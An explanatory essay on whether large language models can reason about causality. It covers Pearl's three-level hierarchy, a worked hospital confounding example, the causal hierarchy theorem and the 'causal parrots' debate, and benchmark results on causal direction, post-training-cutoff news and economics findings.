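# Can large language models reason about causality? The evidence, and the failures on multi-step and numerical tasks

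## What a causal question asks and how it is answered

Causal reasoning means working out what brought something about, and what would happen if somebody acted differently. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often answer causal questions about medicines, prices, car faults and the origins of wars. Researchers still disagree about whether the models reason their way to these answers. Some think they do, at least in part, while others think they repeat causal statements and patterns from the text they learned from. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024) called the question controversial in *CausalEval*, a review of attempts to improve language models' causal reasoning.

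A large amount of accurate data can suggest the wrong answer to a causal question. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a study which finds that people without gum disease own more bookshelves. The finding holds in large samples year after year, but buying bookshelves doesn't protect anyone's gums. People with more money and schooling own more books and also see a dentist more often. Bashir and colleagues define a cause as something that, when perturbed, changes an outcome. By that definition, social position is a cause of gum disease and owning bookshelves is not.

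### Three levels of question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions into three levels. The lowest is association, which concerns what occurs together. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a note on the website of the University of California, Los Angeles, gives the example that a shopper who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss, which a shop can learn from its sales records. The next level is intervention, which concerns what happens if we act, such as doubling the price of toothpaste. Past sales records alone cannot show what would happen, because customers may behave differently at a price they have never seen. The highest level is counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. An example is whether a headache that went away after an aspirin would have gone away without it. No experiment can repeat the same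 occasion without the aspirin. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes intervention questions as usually about the future and counterfactual questions as about the past.

The levels have different notation. P(Y | X=x) is the probability of Y among cases where we observe that X equals x. P(Y | do(X=x)) is the probability of Y when somebody sets X to x from outside. A dice game in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) shows how much these probabilities can differ. Someone rolls two dice out of sight and reports their sum and their difference. If the honest sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be zero. If the reporter decides to write down 2 whatever the dice show, the probability that the difference is zero remains 1/6, because writing the number doesn't change the dice.

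Information from a higher level of the causal hierarchy answers questions at lower levels, but information from a lower level almost never answers higher-level questions without extra assumptions, as Bareinboim and colleagues prove in the causal hierarchy theorem. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, also define the subject partly by its need for assumptions beyond those of ordinary statistics. The assumptions usually take the form of a graph.

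### Graphs and equations

A causal graph is a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects, with no loops. Suppose a hospital has a treatment for an illness. Let Z be severity (1 for severe, 0 for mild), X treatment and Y recovery. Doctors are more likely to treat sicker patients, who recover less often, and the treatment may affect recovery. The graph therefore has three arrows: Z → X, Z → Y and X → Y. Missing arrows matter at least as much as the ones drawn. *Causal evidence in health decision making* stresses that leaving out an arrow assumes one variable has no direct effect on the other. The hospital graph also assumes, for example, that a patient's income does not affect both treatment and recovery.

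A structural causal model adds an equation for each variable, which gives its value from its direct causes and a random term. The random term stands for everything outside the model. For the hospital, let each u be a separate random number, drawn evenly between 0 and 1:

Z = 1 if u_Z < 0.5, otherwise 0

X = 1 if u_X < 0.2 + 0.6Z, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if u_Y < 0.7 + 0.2X − 0.4Z, otherwise 0

The first line sets half the patients to have a severe case and half a mild one. The second assigns the treatment to severe patients with probability 0.8 and to mild patients with probability 0.2. The third sets the recovery rate for severe patients at 0.5 with treatment and 0.3 without, and for mild patients at 0.9 with treatment and 0.7 without.

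To compute the consequences of do(X=1), we cross out the second line, write X = 1 in its place and leave the other two alone. Severity then no longer affects who gets the treatment. When we only observe that X equals 1, we keep all three lines and select the patients for whom the second line produced a 1, most of whom are severe cases. A randomised trial crosses out the second line in practice by assigning treatment with a coin flip rather than a doctor's decision.

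Many statisticians express the same ideas as potential outcomes. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with treatment and one without, and nobody sees both. The average treatment effect (ATE) is the mean outcome if everyone were treated minus the mean outcome if no one were.

### Confounders, mediators and colliders

A confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and it makes their association differ from the treatment's effect on the outcome. Severity is a confounder in the hospital example, and social position is one in the bookshelf study. Analysts adjust for a confounder by comparing people who have the same value of it.

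A mediator is a variable through which a cause acts on its effect. Bashir and colleagues suggest that higher social position improves people's knowledge of oral hygiene, which protects their gums. An analyst who wants to estimate the whole effect of social position should not control for that knowledge, because comparing only people with the same knowledge would remove the part of the effect that acts through it.

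A collider is a common effect of two variables, and adjusting for it can make them appear related when they are not. For example, poor cleaning and a faulty immune response can each cause gum disease. Suppose the two are unrelated in the general population. Among patients with gum disease, one with spotless teeth very probably has an immune problem, since something must have caused the disease. Good cleaning is therefore associated with immune problems in this group, but only because the sample is limited to people with gum disease.

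Adding variables to an analysis can make it worse. In a spreadsheet, confounders, mediators and colliders can all appear as columns that correlate with both the treatment and the outcome. Telling them apart requires a causal graph, and much of that graph has to come from knowledge of how the system works.

### The hospital example, step by step

Published procedures divide the work differently, but the order hardly varies. *DoWhy* (2020), which describes a software library of that name, has four steps: model, identify, estimate and refute. Bashir and colleagues use three. *A causal roadmap for generating high-quality real-world evidence* (Dang, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) has seven, written with drug regulators in mind. In general, the analyst states the question, settles the graph, decides whether the available data can answer the question, calculates or estimates the answer, and states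 how uncertain it is.

For the hospital the question is how much the recovery rate would differ if every patient received the treatment rather than none. (A real study would also have to fix the population, the alternative treatment and the length of follow-up.) The graph is the one with three arrows. In 1,000 patients who match the probabilities exactly, the records look like this:

| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
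|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild | 100 | 90 | 400 | 280 |
| All | 500 | 290 | 500 | 310 |

The tempting move is to compare the bottom row. Among the treated, 80% are severe; among the untreated, 20% are. Hence:

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58

P(Y=1 | X=0) = 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.06 + 0.56 = 0.62

Raw difference = 0.58 − 0.62 = −0.04

The treatment raises recovery by 0.20 among both severe and mild patients, but it looks slightly harmful in the raw comparison because most treated patients were severe and most untreated patients were mild. *Ten quick tips for causal analysis of biomedical omics data* warns that a treatment can seem to raise risk in this way, because the people who received it were already worse off.

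The graph shows what to do about it. Besides the arrow from X to Y there is a second route between them, X ← Z → Y, which starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment. Such a route is a backdoor path. It carries association without carrying any effect of the treatment, and holding Z fixed blocks it. The backdoor formula does this by taking the recovery rate at each level of severity and averaging over the severity of the whole patient population:

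P(Y=1 | do(X=x)) = Σ_z P(Y=1 | X=x, Z=z) P(Z=z)

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.45 = 0.70

P(Y=1 | do(X=0)) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50

ATE = 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20

The raw comparison and the formula average the same recovery rates, but the raw comparison weights them by the mix of severity within each treatment group, while the formula uses the mix among all patients. A large enough trial with random assignment would give the 0.70 and the 0.50 directly.

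Adjustment can also make a treatment look worse, so there is no general rule for which way an unadjusted comparison errs. In a population invented by Bareinboim and colleagues, only people with a natural resistance to a disease develop high blood pressure, and doctors tend to give the drug to people with high blood pressure. Survival is 0.74 among those who took the drug and 0.32 among those who did not. Under intervention, it is 0.25 with the drug and 0.40 without it, so the drug lowers survival even though it appears to raise it.

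### Deciding whether the data can answer, and then estimating

The calculation above involves two separate tasks. Identification is deciding whether an effect can be computed from the kind of data available, and by what formula. Estimation is then computing the effect and its uncertainty from actual data. Bareinboim (2025) describes identification as a procedure that takes three inputs (the question, the assumptions about the causal model, and the data) and determines whether the answer can be computed from them.

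Sometimes the available information does not determine the answer to a causal question. If the hospital had never recorded severity, we would know only that the recovery rate was 0.58 with treatment and 0.62 without. The world described above, where the treatment raises recovery by 0.20, would produce those rates. So would a world where doctors assign treatment by coin toss and it lowers recovery by 0.04. Data from a million more patients would not help us choose between them. Knowing that some hidden common cause exists is not enough either. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two models with the same graph, including the hidden confounder, and the same observable data. Setting X to 1 makes Y occur with probability 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. The models differ only in what happens when X takes a value other than the one the hidden cause would have given it, which occurs only under an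 intervention. The right response to a question like this is abstention, which means declining to give a value when the information does not determine one.

Even when the hospital has recorded severity, the backdoor formula removes all the confounding only if treatment and recovery have no other common cause. Each severity group must also include both treated and untreated patients. If doctors treated every severe patient, the records would contain no recovery rate for untreated severe patients, which the formula needs.

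When analysts can't measure all the confounders, they look for circumstances that divide people into groups almost at random. Bashir and colleagues mention Japan, where patients pay less for dental care from age 70. People just under and just over that age are otherwise much alike, so a jump in dental visits at 70 is probably due to the lower price.

Effects estimated from a sample are also subject to chance. With 1,000 patients like those in the table, a standard 95% confidence interval for the adjusted effect runs from about 0.14 to 0.26. With 100,000, it narrows to between 0.194 and 0.206. The interval for the raw comparison also narrows, running from about −0.046 to −0.034 with 100,000 patients, but it is far from the true effect. Bashir and colleagues distinguish uncertainty due to sampling, which more data reduce, from uncertainty about the causal graph, which more data do not reduce.

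Dang and colleagues use the term "causal gap" for the difference between what an analysis computes and the causal quantity it is meant to estimate. For the raw hospital comparison, the gap is 0.24. In real studies nobody knows its size, so analysts ask how strong an unrecorded confounder would have to be to overturn the result. They also run tests such as one in DoWhy that replaces the real treatment with a dummy, for which a sound analysis should find an effect near zero. People trained in these methods still often make mistakes, so perfection is too high a standard for language models. Dang and colleagues cite a review of studies based on health records and similar data, which found that 95% had at least one avoidable flaw known to cause bias.

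### How a language model goes about such a question

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it builds an answer by doing this repeatedly. When asked about the hospital, it may answer "the treatment is harmful" immediately, or it may first write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought. A short instruction can be enough to prompt one. In *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, Chen, Chen and Lu (2026) added "Let's think Step by Step" to their test questions.

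A reasoning model is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out its working at length before it answers. This is a form of post-training, which comes after a model has learned to predict text. Reinforcement learning makes good outputs more likely by rewarding them. In two of the training methods that Chen and colleagues compared, the reward depended only on the final answer and its format, so no one showed the model the correct steps during that stage.

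Tool use means the model hands part of the job to other software. It might write Python code to compute the weighted averages, or call a library such as DoWhy, and then read the result. Yu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models that used Python tools on the output of a causal expert system made fewer errors than models that did the extra operations themselves. Tools handle the arithmetic, but if the model specifies the wrong variable, they will average over a collider just as they would over a confounder.

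### Three things "can reason about causality" may mean

The least demanding task is recalling causal facts, which means stating a cause-and-effect relation that the training text already contains. For example, a model can correctly answer whether smoking causes lung cancer because thousands of documents state the answer. Such recall is useful, but it need not involve any of the methods described above.

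Another way to answer a causal question is to apply causal rules, deriving the answer from a causal structure and the information supplied with the question. The hospital problem is answered this way. A model can't recall the number 0.20 from memory, and test-writers can keep it from recalling the structure too by giving the variables names that make no sense together. In one problem from Chen and colleagues, traffic congestion affects "appearance". Appearance is high with probability 0.4358 when congestion is low and 0.0511 when congestion is high. The question is whether, in cases where congestion was low, high appearance would have been more likely if congestion had been high. The probability would have fallen by 0.3847, so the answer is no, but the printed solution subtracts in the opposite order and gives "yes". A model that follows the wording of the question would be marked wrong against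 that solution, so even a test with a computable answer needs checking.

The most demanding causal task is finding unknown causes, which means working out from data or experiments a causal relation that nobody has told the model. Some limits on this task apply to people and machines alike. Suppose three on-off variables form a chain, X → Z → Y, where each link copies its input with a 10% chance of error. The reversed chain, Y → Z → X, can generate exactly the same observations, so no amount of observational data can tell the two apart. Forcing X to 1 can, because Y then equals 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the second.

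The labels in the research literature do not follow these distinctions. Yu and colleagues classify two very different tests as "causal discovery": COPA, in which a model picks the more likely cause or effect of an everyday event, and Corr2Cause, in which it works out what follows from a list of stated correlations. A model can answer much of COPA from general knowledge, but it has to apply rules to answer Corr2Cause. Neither test requires a model to find a cause that the test's writers did not already know. A defender who cites good scores on COPA and a critic who cites bad scores on Corr2Cause may both be right, even though they may think they disagree.

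Practical problems tend to mix the three. The hospital's table doesn't show whether severity affects treatment or treatment affects severity. Settling that requires knowing that doctors see how ill a patient is before they prescribe. A model trained on a great deal of medical writing may well supply that fact, but it can still make the mistake of comparing the figures in the bottom row.

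## The argument that language models cannot reason causally, and the replies

Some researchers think that no test score could show a language model reasoning about causes, because the way it learns rules this out. The argument is older than ChatGPT. Pearl (2018) listed seven tasks that he considered beyond the reach of systems which learn only associations. Applied to language models, the reasoning goes like this:

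1. A language model learns from text that other people wrote. It never acts on the world, so its training data are observational.
2. Observational data almost never settle what would happen under an intervention.
3. A larger model, or more data of the same kind, cannot extract what the data do not settle.
4. So scaling up will never give a language model the ability to work out causal answers. At best it will repeat somebody else's.

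The second premise comes from the causal hierarchy theorem. The third follows from a remark by Bareinboim and colleagues that no amount of computing or data will yield higher-level conclusions in a language that can express only lower-level questions.

### What the theorem says

The intervention level "collapses" to the association level if every structural causal model that has the same observable variables as the true model, and matches it on all observational probabilities, also matches it on all interventional ones. If that happened, anyone with perfect records could work out the effects of actions from any model that fitted those records.

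The theorem states that the models in which any level collapses to a lower one form a set of measure zero, so a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them. There are no exceptions between association and intervention, because for every model there is another that fits the same observations but predicts a different result for some intervention. The exceptions occur between intervention and counterfactuals, as in a system where X is a coin flip and Y always copies X.

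Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with two fair coin flips per patient. In one world, the first coin determines who gets a treatment and the second determines who recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In another world, patients get the treatment when their two coins match. They recover if the first coin lands heads, or if they are treated and their coins land tails then heads. That last case never arises naturally, because patients whose coins differ go untreated. Both worlds therefore produce the same records, with a quarter of patients in each combination of treatment and recovery. If a doctor treats everyone, the recovery rate stays at 1/2 in the first world but rises to 3/4 in the second.

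A randomised trial would tell those two worlds apart, but it would not answer every counterfactual question. In a third possible world, treated patients recover if the second coin lands heads, and untreated patients recover if it lands tails. A trial there would find a recovery rate of 1/2 with or without treatment, as in the first world. But every treated patient who died in the third world would have survived without the treatment, while no treated patient who died in the first world would have.

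All of this assumes that we have only the data. Bareinboim and colleagues warn in a footnote that the theorem is not a general impossibility result for causal inference. If we add a causal graph, observational data can be enough, as they were for the hospital's 0.20. Milder assumptions can let us recover parts of the graph itself. One of them, faithfulness, rules out causal links that leave no trace in the observed associations, so it would exclude the second coin world. The theorem doesn't restrict where the added causal knowledge comes from.

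### Causal facts in the training text

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, consider a possible exception to this argument, in which the observational data themselves contain the causal assumptions. A scientist can measure altitude and temperature in many places and infer that one affects the other, while a language model can read on Wikipedia that it gets colder as you go up. That sentence gives the model interventional knowledge without measuring anything. Other sentences it reads are false, which is how Zečević and colleagues explain the mixture of right and wrong answers.

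They express the idea with what they call a meta structural causal model. Let M₁ be a structural causal model of some part of the world. A second model, M₂, is "meta" with respect to M₁ if we can use the observational distribution of M₂ to answer questions about interventions in M₁. The observations in M₂ are facts about how M₁ works.

Their example starts from a published finding that countries which eat more chocolate per head have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of 0.791. National wealth is a plausible common cause. In a simplified version, a fair coin decides whether a country is rich. It eats a lot of chocolate only if it is rich and a second coin lands heads, and it has many laureates only if it is rich and a third coin lands heads. With X for high chocolate consumption and Y for many laureates:

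P(Y=1) = 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4

P(Y=1 | X=1) = 1/2, because a country that eats a lot of chocolate must be rich

P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) = 1/4, because handing out chocolate makes nobody rich

The meta model has one variable, whose value is the causal graph of the first model. In that graph, wealth points to chocolate and to laureates, and there is no arrow between chocolate and laureates. Anyone who observes the variable, for instance by reading an article about the finding, can tell that the answer to the intervention question is 1/4 rather than 1/2.

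Zečević and colleagues conjecture that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it does so only because the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimised its training error. They therefore call such models "causal parrots".

However, a model that could only repeat the graph could not get the answer in their own example, because the graph contains no numbers. To get from the graph to 1/4, a reader has to apply causal rules in a simple case. The reader has to notice the missing arrow, conclude that changing chocolate consumption does not affect the number of laureates, and then use the ordinary frequency of Y.

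The conjecture is also very hard to test. According to Zečević and colleagues, proving it would require identifying the meta model behind the causal facts in the training data, showing that those facts are the best answers as measured by training error, and showing that language models give them. They call the first two conditions "arguably infeasible" to check, so their experiments address only the third, which a model that reasoned its way to the facts would also satisfy.

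### The tests on GPT-3 and GPT-4

The experiments tested OpenAI's GPT-3, Aleph Alpha's Luminous and Meta's OPT, and later GPT-4. All four models are long out of date, and their scores now matter mainly as evidence about the conjecture.

One set had 20 questions about causal chains, such as whether A causes C if A causes B and B causes C. The chains had up to ten variables, and some questions shuffled the statements or asked about only part of a chain. GPT-3 got 45% right, Luminous 50% and OPT 20%. Always answering "yes" would have scored 75%. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 got everything right. Luminous and OPT rose to 75% and 80%, but in some set-ups they gave the same answer to every question. GPT-4 scored 100% without any examples.

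Zečević and colleagues distrust both perfect scores. The worked examples showed GPT-3 the steps, so it may have copied the pattern. GPT-4 may have trained on the questions, since an earlier version of the paper was already public. These doubts are reasonable, but the results of a further test don't fit the conjecture well. The test used invented words, with questions such as whether a "Quab" causes a "Wahrg". GPT-3 got none of the six questions right without examples, and GPT-4 got all six. The warning about GPT-4's training data applies to the chains of letters, not to these questions.

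Quabs are made up, so GPT-4 could not have memorised what they cause. A defender of the conjecture could reply that GPT-4 had memorised the general rule that if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C. But using that rule on unfamiliar names is still applying a causal rule, though a very simple one.

In another experiment, the models had to recall six small causal graphs, on subjects such as driving and cancer, without seeing any measurements. They answered questions like "Does X cause Y?" for every pair of variables in both directions, in five wordings. The F1 score, which penalises both missing and invented links and equals 1 for a perfect graph, ranged from 0.11 to 0.47 for GPT-3 and from 0.51 to 0.64 for GPT-4. But on a simple count of wrong links, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3 on four of the five graphs where both had scores. GPT-3's graphs also changed considerably with the wording.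 The sixth graph included whether two people called John and Mary would telephone after an alarm. GPT-4 replied that it had no information about them, which seems fair, and the researchers left that graph unscored.

These results are poor for a task that requires only recall. They are evidence that the models of the time were unreliable, and Zečević and colleagues call those models underwhelming parrots. But the results do not support the claim in the paper's abstract that a language model cannot be causal.

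### Rules, experiments and text that describes them

The simplest reply is that the argument treats two different abilities as one. The theorem limits what anyone can learn from observational data alone, so it applies to finding unknown causes but not to calculating an answer from a graph and a table that the user has supplied, as in the hospital problem. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given model can do this calculation reliably.

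A second reply concerns the first premise. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) distinguish passive data from observational data. Someone who reads about a clinical trial learns its results passively, but the results are still experimental. Text from the internet includes papers, explanations, and accounts of programmers changing one thing after another until a fault disappears. English can also express questions at all three levels, so the remark about languages restricted to lower levels doesn't apply to it.

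Lampinen and colleagues then asked whether a system could learn to experiment just by reading about experiments. They built small worlds of five variables, A to E, with a new causal graph each time. An expert program intervened on every variable to see what changed, then chose the best intervention for raising a target variable. They trained a neural network only to imitate records of the expert. In all the records, D had no influence on E, even indirectly. They then let the network choose its own interventions in worlds where D was the strongest influence on E.

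The network earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than those made by simple rules, including two rules based on correlations and one that repeated whichever action had given the target its highest value. In a harder version with ten variables, only five mattered in each world, and a cue showed which five. The network learned to experiment on just those five, even when that combination had not appeared in training.

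These results are consistent with the theorem, because the network had to intervene during the test to succeed. A follow-up experiment confirmed that observation alone was not enough. The network had passively learned a procedure for finding causes, and it got the causal information by using that procedure.

The same paper tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. In a written game, objects differed in colour, shape and texture, and one of these properties determined which object won a reward. The model could alter objects to find out which property it was. Its prompt contained four example games, in which only two of the three properties ever determined the reward. Chinchilla could still handle games where the third property did, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers had also selected the examples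 for how well they worked. The result therefore shows that such a strategy can transfer from text under favourable conditions and in a very small environment. Lampinen and colleagues say they don't consider passive learning as good as active learning.

The first premise is weaker still for models that act. Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the intervention level, because the learner sees the consequences of its own actions. Those consequences may be narrow. If the reward is a score for the final answer, training teaches a model how its words affect its score, but nothing new about how a drug affects patients. A model can learn more by using tools. When it changes one line of a program and runs it again, it is carrying out an experiment, and it can learn a causal fact that appears nowhere in its training text. It can do this only for systems it has access to, which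 are far more often software than patients.

### What an adaptable agent must have learned

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) assume that an agent copes well with changes to its environment and prove what it must have learned. An agent is anything that makes decisions in pursuit of a measurable goal. It copes well if its regret, the gap between its expected result and the best possible one, stays small. The changes are interventions on variables in the environment, such as fixing a variable at some value or adding noise to it, and mixtures of these interventions. The agent knows which change has occurred but is not retrained.

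They prove that in almost all such tasks, the agent's best decisions under every possible mixture of changes determine the whole causal graph of the variables that affect its goal, along with their probabilities. In the proof, we gradually vary the mixture of two changes until the agent switches from one decision to another. The two decisions are equally good at the switching point, which gives an equation for the unknown probabilities. We can recover the causal model from enough of these equations. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, we recover an approximate model that may miss weak causal links. Its error grows in proportion to the agent's regret (how far it falls short of optimal) while the regret is small.

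In one of their examples, a doctor moves to a ward where every patient has already had a certain treatment. To judge patients' risks well there without trial and error, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms. According to the theorem, a medical AI system needs the same knowledge to do this.

The assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, including ones it can't observe. The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities, since otherwise the agent has nothing to adapt to. And the decision must not affect anything in the environment that in turn affects whether the agent achieves its goal. This last condition allows diagnosis and prediction but excludes treating a patient. Richens and Everitt expect that it could be removed.

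Nobody has shown that a language model meets these conditions, so the theorem does not prove that any language model has a causal model. It does rule out a system that adapts well to every such change while knowing nothing about causes, which the parrot image suggests is possible. The theorem does not get around the causal hierarchy theorem, because good decisions under interventions already contain interventional information, which the agent must get from some source. Richens and Everitt note that if the training data do not determine the causal model, no agent can learn it from them, whatever the reward.

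*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent that optimizes only for the immediate result can be optimal without learning how its actions change the world, so success at one-step tasks is weak evidence of a world model. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) describes a family of systems in which a short, fixed-length description is enough to answer every observational question, but the description needed to answer interventional questions grows with the square of the system's size. A model that stored only the short description could predict observations perfectly while containing almost no information about interventions. This is a worst case for training on observations alone, so it applies less directly to models trained on text that reports experiments.

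### Pearl's changing position

Zečević and colleagues open their paper with the verdict that large AI models are "castles in the air", which they attribute to Judea Pearl. Jitendra Malik, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, said it at a Stanford workshop, as Marcus and Davis (2021) report in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*. Malik (2021) confirms this in *Response on "Foundation Models"* and explains that he meant the models' lack of contact with the physical world through senses and movement, not the causal hierarchy.

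Pearl was also sceptical, but on different grounds. In a passage quoted by Lampinen and colleagues, he argued that a system which only optimises some property of observed data stays at the level of association, however sophisticated that property is. He also asked, in a tweet quoted by Marcus and Davis, which scientific principle would let the new models escape the theoretical limits of learning from data.

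In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked Pearl for his first reactions to ChatGPT and GPT-4. Pearl said he had been forced to "reconsider my proof" because he had not allowed for training text that contains causal information. He said the restrictions of the causal hierarchy "do not hold anymore because the data is text". He had tested ChatGPT with his example of a prisoner facing two riflemen, either of whose shots would be fatal. After some prompting, it correctly explained that the prisoner would still have died if one of them had not fired, and Pearl graded the answer A+.

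With this, Pearl gave up the general form of the argument from the theorem, but he did not concede that the models reason causally. He said that ChatGPT has no causal model of its own, and he put reinforcement learning at "level one and three-fourths". In his view, a program that learns chess by playing can compare moves it has tried, but without a causal model it can't work out the effect of an untried move or of two actions combined. In an interview for the Causal Bandits Podcast, he called the output of language models a "salad of rumors", according to the written summary *Aleksander Molak interviews Judea Pearl*.

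The philosophers Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, conclude that models like GPT-4 have refuted Pearl's critique of AI. They still see value in structural causal models and in giving AI systems a separate engine for causal inference.

Experiments can check Pearl's remaining objection. He told Mackenzie that if you gave ChatGPT a problem about inoculations with the same causal structure as the firing squad problem, you would have to prompt it from scratch, because "it won't generalize."

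## Naming causes from general knowledge and from a text

A question about causes can test general knowledge or reading comprehension. Anyone who knows a little medicine can say whether smoking causes lung cancer, but to say what caused the fire in a particular insurance report, they have to read the report, which may describe something unusual. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) makes a similar distinction between general causal relations and particular ones, such as whether smoking caused one patient's cancer. Benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions with agreed answers) often mix tests of knowledge and reading, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

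### Which of two familiar things is the cause

The simplest test is to give a model the names of two variables and ask which causes the other. *Bridging Causal Discovery and Large Language Models* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) includes a typical prompt, which asks whether lung cancer is more likely to cause smoking or smoking to cause lung cancer. The model gets no measurements, whereas traditional programs for finding causes use the measurements and ignore the variable names, according to *Causal Inference with Large Language Model* (2024).

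The optimistic case comes from Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*. They asked models directly which variable in each pair causes the other, and the models did very well on the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a standard collection for testing statistical programs. Other researchers got similar results. In *An Explainable AI Approach to Large Language Model Assisted Causal Model Auditing* (2023), GPT-4 gave the correct direction in 103 of 110 queries (94%).

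This ability can supply background facts like those the hospital analysis needed. But correct answers about pairs can still produce a wrong causal graph. In an example from Wan and colleagues, A causes B and B causes C in a chain. "A causes C" is a correct answer about the pair, but an arrow from A to C would be wrong in a graph that includes B. If a question offers only two directions, the model also can't answer that neither variable causes the other. A system of 20 variables has 190 pairs, most of which may have no direct link.

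Zečević and colleagues object that high accuracy on the Tübingen pairs does not show that a model can infer causes, especially when it has not used the data. It may only be recalling causal facts. The same objection applies to the textbook graphs that researchers often use as tests, since those graphs are on the internet.

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) tests this with four causal graphs that experts had agreed on and published in scientific papers after the models' training data ended. Methods based on language models did much worse on these graphs than they usually do on BNLearn, a popular collection of older graphs. Their advantage over a traditional statistical program was also much smaller on a new graph about Alzheimer's disease than on Asia, a small textbook graph. However, the new graphs may simply be harder.

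*DMCD* (2026) reports contrary evidence from a system that combines a language model's reading of variable descriptions with statistics. Because the model might have remembered the published graphs, the developers disguised clues that could link each dataset to its source paper. The system still produced good graphs, with an F1 score of 0.79 on an environmental dataset and up to 0.88 on data from monitoring computer systems. These scores are for the whole system, including its statistics.

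The two results are compatible because disguising the source stops a model from recalling a graph it has seen but doesn't remove its general knowledge. A model that has read about computer systems can guess that heavy traffic slows a server without having seen a graph that shows this. This is still mostly recall, but the model has to combine separate facts.

### Questions newer than the training data

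Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried to rule out memory by testing four models on news published after their training data ended. The training data ended between September 2021 and August 2023, and the articles, from the BBC and the *Guardian*, appeared between January and April 2024. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn the articles into multiple-choice questions, each with a short background passage. For a harder version, they also used it to generate false causes and effects as wrong options. They compared the resulting test, CausalProbe 2024, with older tests such as COPA, whose text dates from before 2011, and e-CARE, a later set of common-sense questions.

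| | COPA | e-CARE | CausalProbe, easy | CausalProbe, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% | 68.4% | 61.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 93.7% | 77.8% | 71.5% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94.8% | 81.4% | 73.2% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99.1% | 86.1% | 75.8% | 69.2% |

Chi and colleagues concluded that models retrieve causal knowledge and do not reason to new causal knowledge. The drop is large, but the tests differ in more than age. COPA offers only two options, while the hard version of CausalProbe has wrong options written to mislead. There is also some doubt about the answer key, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the questions from the full articles, yet its own answers matched the key only 67% of the time on the hard version.

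Later models have almost no trouble with these questions. *CausalityCheck* (Li, Duo and colleagues, 2026) adapted and checked 1,200 questions from the hard version, then tested 18 models on part of the resulting set. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 all scored above 99% on questions in the original format. Li and colleagues attribute this to training, since news from 2024 is now old enough to be in the models' data. That may be part of the explanation, but when they replaced a key name in each story with an invented word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still scored 100% and GPT-5.1 scored 99.4%. A model that relied on remembering the story should have scored lower. Models have probably also become better at reading short passages.

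### Findings from economics and finance journals

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Causal Reasoning with Scientifically Validated Relationships*, used published research and tried to exclude outside knowledge through instructions. They collected the titles and abstracts of 14,977 papers from eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of GPT-5, listed the causal claims in each abstract five times, and the researchers kept the 11,869 claims that appeared in at least four of the lists. They then wrote four kinds of question and removed each question that three small models all answered correctly, leaving 29,972 questions.

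One kind of question states a claim from a paper and asks whether it is true. Two others give one finding and ask about a related claim. For example, a paper reported that cheap, universal childcare in Quebec increased hostile parenting, and the question is whether it also worsened parents' health. The last kind asks whether one thing increases another, decreases it or has no effect on it.

The best of the eight models, Qwen3-32B, got 60.6% right, and GPT-5 got 30.4%. Lee and colleagues took this as evidence that current models struggle with causal understanding. The published counts of how often each answer is correct suggest a different reading, because every claim in the first kind of question is true, and "true" or "increase" is the most common answer in the others. The last column below shows the score from always giving the most common answer.

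| Question | GPT-5 | Qwen3-32B | Most common answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this claim true? | 29.3% | 71.3% | 100% |
| Another effect of the same cause | 32.9% | 53.0% | 69.9% |
| Another cause of the same effect | 24.7% | 35.1% | 76.0% |
| Increase, decrease or no effect? | 34.4% | 70.2% | 65.4% |
| All | 30.4% | 60.6% | 79.9% |

No model reached the 79.9% in the last row, but that doesn't mean the models understand less than a program that reads nothing. The instructions limited them to the information in the question, which usually doesn't settle the answer. For example, knowing that childcare made parents more hostile doesn't show how it affected their health. A model that followed the instructions strictly had no grounds for calling most of these claims true, and it had no option to abstain.

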